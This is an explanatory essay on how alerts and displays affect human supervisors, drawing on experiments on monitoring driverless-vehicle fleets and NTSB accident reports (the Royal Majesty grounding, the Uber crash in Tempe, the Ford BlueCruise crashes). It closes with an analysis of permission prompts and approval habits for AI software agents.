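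The markings increased the share of hazards people identified correctly, but the effect was small overall (p = .012) and came mainly from one type of hazard. These were objects between or near parked vehicles, such as a toy car or an unattended pushchair, that suggest a child may be about to appear. The markings made no significant difference to how well people identified pedestrians stepping into the road, because a pedestrian in front of a vehicle is hard to miss even without a marking.

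Participants also found the task easier with boxes. Their average difficulty rating fell from 2.7 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale, and adding the warning sign to the box did not lower it further. The boxes did not change how dangerous people thought the situations were.

Six people found the boxes on objects misleading, and seven did not see an empty pushchair or parked bicycles as a potential hazard. A box round a toy car draws the eye to the car, but the danger is the child who may follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded gaze and reaction times but did not analyse them in this paper. Those data could show whether people who did not understand why an object was boxed had still looked at it, like the pilots who fixated on the wrong autopilot mode and did nothing.

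### Monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles

Unlike a remote driver, who watches one road, a fleet monitor watches several and passes any vehicle in trouble to someone else. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) studied this job by having 24 people watch videos of simulated vehicles driving around Coventry. Each person did four 15-minute trials, one each with three, five, seven and nine videos on a 50-inch screen. The vehicles stopped often, usually for about 20 seconds, at traffic lights, in congestion or to let passengers on and off. Participants had to pick out the vehicles that were stuck or had stopped driving themselves and assign them to another operator.

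Each picture had a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary, a text message giving its reason for stopping, and a coloured border showing the vehicle's own assessment of the risk. About once every ten minutes, each vehicle made a longer stop designed to prompt a call for help. Bogg and Birrell call the harmless stops "distractors".

Their main report on the experiment, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), examines fleet size. Situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. People with only three vehicles tended to micromanage and called for help when none was needed. According to the abstract, people could handle temporary surges to nine vehicles without significant loss of performance, but a Coventry University press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), reports a considerable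 drop at nine. The abstract's wording is probably closer to the statistical result, but a drop that isn't statistically significant with 24 people can still matter on a road.

The press release also gives an average response time of 13 seconds and describes the participants as experienced drivers with little practice at monitoring. They valued clear and timely information from the vehicles but found too many messages distracting.

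These limits apply to monitoring alone and should be lower if the same person also has to solve the problems. In a later review, *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) question commercial plans for one remote operator to supervise more than 30 vehicles. They argue that fragmented attention and communication delays leave the operator less capacity to step in on time.

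Researchers at North Carolina State University have proposed that remote operators watch more closely and get more information from the vehicle, so that they can anticipate problems instead of waiting for a call. They expect this to improve situation awareness and speed up responses, but have yet to test it (NC State, 2026). The behaviour of the people with three vehicles suggests a risk that operators with time to study every stop will also find more reasons to interfere.

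### An alert that told people to wait

The border was green while a vehicle was moving and red if the vehicle could not determine whether it could continue. The border could turn amber if the vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. Bogg and Birrell expected amber to draw people's attention to vehicles that might be stuck. To test this, they did not show amber at the last stop of one vehicle in each trial, and predicted that people would then miss more vehicles that needed help.

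Instead, people intervened more often without the amber border, both when the vehicle needed help (hits, p = .004) and when it did not (false alarms, p = .002). The missing alert therefore made people readier to call for help, but did not clearly make them better at telling which vehicles needed it.

The instructions probably explain this. The researchers had designed amber as an alarm, but they told participants it meant that the vehicle had stopped and estimated that the stop was probably temporary. Anyone who believed this had good reason to leave an amber vehicle alone.

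Bogg and Birrell give a more psychological explanation. Unfinished events bother people, and doing something feels more responsible than waiting, so the pressure to intervene builds while a vehicle stands still. The alert relieves that pressure because it makes the vehicle appear aware of its situation. Some of their other results fit this explanation. More than half of all unnecessary interventions involved vehicles dropping off or picking up passengers. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average and gave the monitor no sign of progress. One participant described starting to suspect a malfunction as time passed without news. The likelihood of an intervention also rose steeply with the length of the stop (r = .83). Part of that correlation may only reflect the design, since stops that needed help were longer, but the distractors that people acted on also lasted longer than average.

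The two explanations are compatible. People became more uneasy the longer a vehicle stood still, and a signal that meant "probably temporary" calmed them.

### What the missing alert looked like

The test has several weaknesses. Each participant saw only four stops without the expected alert, two that needed help and two that did not. These always came at the end of a vehicle's video, while the comparison stops came from throughout the trials. If people grew more impatient or suspicious towards the end, they would have intervened more even if the missing alert had no effect. The researchers did compare the unmarked distractors with marked ones of similar length, so duration is unlikely to explain the result for distractors.

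The border is a bigger problem. When Bogg and Birrell withheld the amber, the border did not change colour, so it presumably stayed green. Participants had learned that green meant "not stopped", yet they could see that the vehicle was still and its timer was running. A vehicle whose border stays green after it stops may well have a fault, and calling for help is a sensible response. If so, the experiment compared a correct reassurance with a display that contradicted itself. The blue tick in Bahodi and colleagues' list raises the same doubt.

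People who have seen amber borders on most long stops may wonder why one is missing, which wouldn't happen to people who have never had coloured borders. People without borders might therefore intervene less than those who see an unexpected green one, and possibly no more than those who see amber. The result therefore does not show that removing amber alerts from a control room would make its staff intervene more. Testing that would require a separate group whose pictures never had coloured borders.

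Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when it is performing as expected and send no message when it is unsure. The advice to confirm is well founded, because the vehicles' text messages had the strongest effect on what people did. When a vehicle requested help, people provided it 92 per cent of the time, and when it did not, they left it alone 94 per cent of the time. Sending no message when the vehicle is unsure seems risky, because a person watching nine pictures would have to notice that a confirmation had not arrived, and Foroughi and colleagues found that people overlook missing signals far more often than false ones. A message such as "stopped, cause unknown" would convey the same doubt without relying on anyone to notice a missing confirmation.

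The amber border could also reassure operators wrongly, since it reduced calls for vehicles that needed help as well as for those that did not. Most stops in ordinary service are harmless, so the border could prevent many needless calls for each useful one it discouraged. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the harm a missed call causes, which is small if a bus waits an extra minute in a lay-by but may be great if it blocks a junction.

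Depending on its stated meaning, an alert can therefore make people more or less likely to intervene. Bahodi and colleagues' orange icon prompted students to intervene, while Bogg and Birrell's amber border led people to hold back. A direct test would show two groups the same amber border, telling one that it means "probably temporary" and the other "may need help". If the wording alone reversed the effect, designers would have to test the explanation operators receive in training as carefully as the signal itself.

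## Accident reports and records from systems in use

Bogg and Birrell's participants watched for 15 minutes at a time and knew that some of the vehicles would need help. On a working ship or in a test car, months can pass without a failure, and the crew doesn't know when to expect one. After an accident, investigators can often reconstruct what the display showed, and sometimes where the operator was looking. Three reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, include detailed reconstructions of this kind.

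### A one-second alarm at sea

In June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston, carrying 1,509 people, when it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

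The aerial cable of the satellite receiver came loose 52 minutes after departure. Without a signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The signal later returned for about three minutes and then failed for good. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's positions, which no longer reflected the effects of wind and current. The ship drifted west of its route while the map on the bridge showed it on course.

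The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm. From then on, its small screen showed "SOL" and "DR", meaning it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat, so probably nobody heard the chirps. The receiver could also have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

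The NTSB writes that the crew missed the problem for more than 34 hours, though the ship's log suggests it was about 33 and a half, counting from the first loss of signal to the grounding. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour using coordinates from this receiver. If they kept to the schedule, they read its screen more than 30 times while it showed SOL and DR. All the watch officers said afterwards that they had not seen these letters, although they knew what the letters meant. They may have looked at the letters without noticing them, like the pilots who fixated on the wrong autopilot mode, but nobody recorded their eye movements. The crew noticed the letters straight after the grounding, once they had a reason to check.

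The letters were technically an alert, since they were meant to mark the loss of signal, but they were little better than an unflagged display because they helped only someone who already suspected a problem.

### The alarm that stayed silent

The officers relied on a different alarm. The autopilot calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and compared it with the receiver's. If the two differed by more than 200 metres, a loud alarm sounded. On earlier voyages, this alarm had usually gone off when the satellite signal became unreliable for a few minutes, so the officers had learned to expect it whenever the satellite data was bad.

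This time the receiver was using dead reckoning too, with the same compass and speed data as the autopilot. The two positions agreed, so the alarm did not sound. The receiver did label its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check the label.

Relying on the absence of an alarm had a serious consequence here. That absence would have been good evidence if the two positions had come from independent sources, but both depended on the same inputs. The ship also had a receiver for Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The autopilot could use only one receiver at a time and did not compare them. An alarm that sounded when the two receivers disagreed would have detected this failure, and probably others that nobody had foreseen.

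A depth alarm might also have helped. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but investigators found it set to zero, the setting for harbour, where it would otherwise sound all the time. This left the ship without a depth alarm at sea. At the usual setting, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The NTSB concluded that a connected external alarm, or a sound that continued until someone silenced it, would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. Either probably would have, but the officers knew that signal trouble usually passed within minutes, so one of them might have silenced the alarm and assumed that the signal would return. An alarm that repeated for as long as the fault lasted would have been safer.

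The events of the last evening are another reason for caution, because explicit warnings from people failed while the map showed the ship on course. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights not normally visible from the shipping lane, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. They said the second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. A warning that contradicts a convincing display may need to direct the operator to a specific check, such as comparing the two receivers.

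### What the software knew in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* (2018) states that the system "is not designed to alert the operator" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reports instead that the software did have an alert for this situation, but that it sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

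| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; predicted no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Placed an unknown object partly in the car's path; planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
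| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency; suppressed braking for one second; gave no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the steering wheel |

The software detected Herzberg in good time but did not correctly predict her path. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. For more than four seconds after detecting her, it therefore registered no failure that it could have reported.

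Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber could have required less evidence for an alert than for braking, which makes sense because needless hard braking can cause a crash, while a needless alert mostly loses some of the operator's trust.

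### Would an earlier alert have saved her?

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would almost certainly have come too late. The operator looked up on her own about a second before impact, so the alert could have given her perhaps a fifth of a second more. To stop the car before it reached Herzberg, she would have had to brake fully about two seconds before impact.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 variations, braking alone slowed the car enough for her to get clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour. These results are optimistic because the simulation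 assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but track tests with a similar car and a dummy supported them.

The warning alone would probably have helped much less. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard (cited in NTSB, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026). With the same delay, the Tempe operator would have responded half a second before impact, even if she had looked up as soon as the warning sounded.

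About 19 minutes before the crash, the software signalled that it was about to disengage, and the same operator took control three seconds later. This is only one case, and the report does not establish what she was looking at when the alert began. A three-second response, though fast enough for that handover, would have been too slow to avoid hitting the pedestrian, even with Volvo's warning.

Watching the road would have made more difference. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The operator told investigators that she was monitoring the software's screen and that neither of her phones was in use. The final report contradicts both statements. The screen had shown nothing that needed a response, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the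 time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

The NTSB judged the operator's distraction to be the main cause of the crash, but Uber had made such lapses more likely and harder to catch. About five months earlier, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. This operator had completed the same route 73 times under software control, and each uneventful trip gave her less reason to expect trouble.

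### Alerts about the driver

After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that alerted operators when they looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. This kind of alert is triggered by the operator's behaviour, so it can sound when the automation is working perfectly and stay silent while an attentive operator heads towards a hazard that the software has missed. A failure alert is triggered by a problem with the machine or on the road, and can sound even when the operator is already watching.

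The difference mattered in two fatal crashes in 2024, which the NTSB covered together in its 2026 report. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was on a motorway using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. The driver may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take over. A camera tracks the driver's gaze, and the system alerts the driver after five seconds of looking away from the road. If the driver keeps looking away, the system adds signals and eventually slows the car.

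In San Antonio, Texas, one of these cars, a Ford, hit a stationary Honda at almost 75 miles an hour and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been looking at the central screen for directions to a charging station. The system had alerted him to his inattention 29 seconds before the crash and again eight seconds before it.

At that speed, the Ford was about 270 metres from the Honda when the second alert came. The road was lit and straight, and a driver could see the Honda from about 400 metres. Another driver had already swerved around it. If the Ford's driver had looked up at the alert and kept looking, he would probably have had time to react.

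Instead, he was soon glancing back and forth between the road and the screen. He spent most of the last five seconds looking at the screen. The NTSB says in one passage that he looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds of that time, and in another that he did so for about one second. The monitoring system still rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no further alert.

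The reason was that a glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer the system used to measure attention. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96 per cent of the time looking elsewhere without ever triggering an alert. The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers when many short distractions add up over a longer period.

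The second crash, in Philadelphia, involved a different weakness. Ford's system could not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at something held in front of it, so a driver holding a phone in the right place could count as attentive. The driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone when her car hit stationary vehicles at 72 miles an hour in a work zone with a limit of 45, killing two people.

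### The failure that nobody announced

Neither attention alert in San Antonio warned the driver that the car might not stop for the Honda. Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 miles an hour, because sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars at long range. The emergency braking system could in principle have responded, but it did not request braking before the crash. Ford told investigators it would not expect this generation of sensors to reach a high enough confidence level for braking in such conditions.

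A car cannot warn about an object it has not recognised, but its software can detect when it is travelling above 65 miles an hour and could tell the driver that the cruise control will not brake for stationary vehicles at that speed. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. A message when the car first passes the threshold would probably work better than a permanent symbol, which might be as easy to overlook as the letters on the Royal Majesty's receiver. The investigators did not test either option.

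The driver may also have received a collision warning. Ford's warning system is separate from its emergency braking and can sometimes respond to less evidence. The part of the car that should have recorded any warning contained no data from the crash, perhaps because the impact cut off its power, so there is no way to tell whether the driver ignored a warning about the Honda or never received one. An ignored warning would call for a better signal, while a missing one would call for better detection. The NTSB recommended that regulators require cars with partial automation to record their driver alerts, which would show whether drivers in future crashes had been warned.

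### What accident files leave out

These three investigations establish that, in real use, a crew can overlook a small status label for more than a day, software can detect a person seconds before it alerts anyone, and a driver can satisfy an attention monitor while hardly watching the road. One well-documented case is enough to show that each of these can happen. Finding out how common they are, or how many accidents a better alert would prevent, requires other evidence.

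Accident reports are a poor sample for judging alerts because failures caught with the help of an alert rarely lead to a report. Suppose that 19,000 failures occur in systems with alerts and 1,000 in systems without them, and that supervisors catch 99 per cent of failures with alerts and 90 per cent without. They would miss 190 failures with alerts and 100 without. A count of accidents alone would therefore be almost twice as high for systems with alerts, even though alerts had cut the chance of a miss from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

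Accident counts may also be incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents involving partial automation to the US road safety regulator. It had heard about 16 from drivers or their representatives, and listed the cars' own data transmissions as the source for only two.

Routine logs avoid part of this problem because they include alerts that were not followed by accidents. They could help in air traffic control, for example, where controllers receive warnings when two aircraft may come too close or when one is flying too low. But if a log shows no response to a warning, the aircraft may have been in no danger, the controller may have given an instruction before the warning appeared, or the controller may have missed it.

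This matters for the claim that people learn from false alerts to ignore true ones, as they did in some laboratory experiments. Two control centres might each have 100 true alerts, but one has 50 false alerts and the other 150. If controllers in both act on every true alert and no false ones, a third of alerts go unanswered in the first centre and 60 per cent in the second. Neither group has made a mistake, but the higher rate could be misread as complacency. A fair test has to compare responses to true alerts only, and count an instruction given just before an alert as a response.

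### Approving what a software agent does

Supervising software agents raises a similar problem with logs. Software agents are AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. One common way to supervise them is a permission prompt, in which the agent describes a planned action and waits for the user to approve or refuse it.

A prompt that appears before every action does not distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, although it looks like an alert and requires a response. In signal detection terms, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100 per cent. The user still has to find the harmful actions, just as on an unflagged display.

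The prompt's one big advantage over the displays in the accidents is that the action waits until the user responds, whereas the car in Tempe kept moving while its operator looked at her phone. An inattentive user will delay the agent's work but will not let a harmful action through, unless they habitually click "approve".

That habit forms easily. If an agent proposes 200 actions in a day and one is harmful, someone who approves everything is right 99.5 per cent of the time. Approving an action lets the work continue, and checking it carefully nearly always reveals nothing wrong. In laboratory studies, people learned to ignore alerts that were correct far more often than one time in 200.

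The approval rate is a poor measure of whether the supervision works. In this example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 per cent of actions and a careless one 100 per cent. A high approval rate would be more worrying with a less reliable agent, but judging this requires knowing how many actions were harmful. To measure missed harmful actions, a company would have to review a sample of approved actions independently, or insert safe test actions that a careful user ought to refuse. Response times would also be a useful clue, since nobody can properly read a long command in half a second.

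An alternative is to let most actions run and ask only about those that a filter flags as risky. The prompt then becomes a real alert, which can miss harmful actions. Suppose that the filter flags 90 per cent of harmful actions, and that users refuse 80 per cent of those because they see fewer prompts and read them properly. They would stop 72 per cent of harmful actions, even if they noticed none of the unflagged ones. The filter is an improvement if the same users would stop only half of harmful actions when asked about everything, but it makes matters slightly worse if they would stop three quarters.

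These percentages are invented, and the real ones will vary with the agent, the task and the user. The harm from a missed action also varies. A user can usually undo an edit to a file with a saved earlier version, but not a payment or a sent message. It therefore makes sense to keep asking the user about actions that cannot be undone, even when the filter classifies them as safe, and to let the agent make reversible edits without a prompt to save the user's attention.
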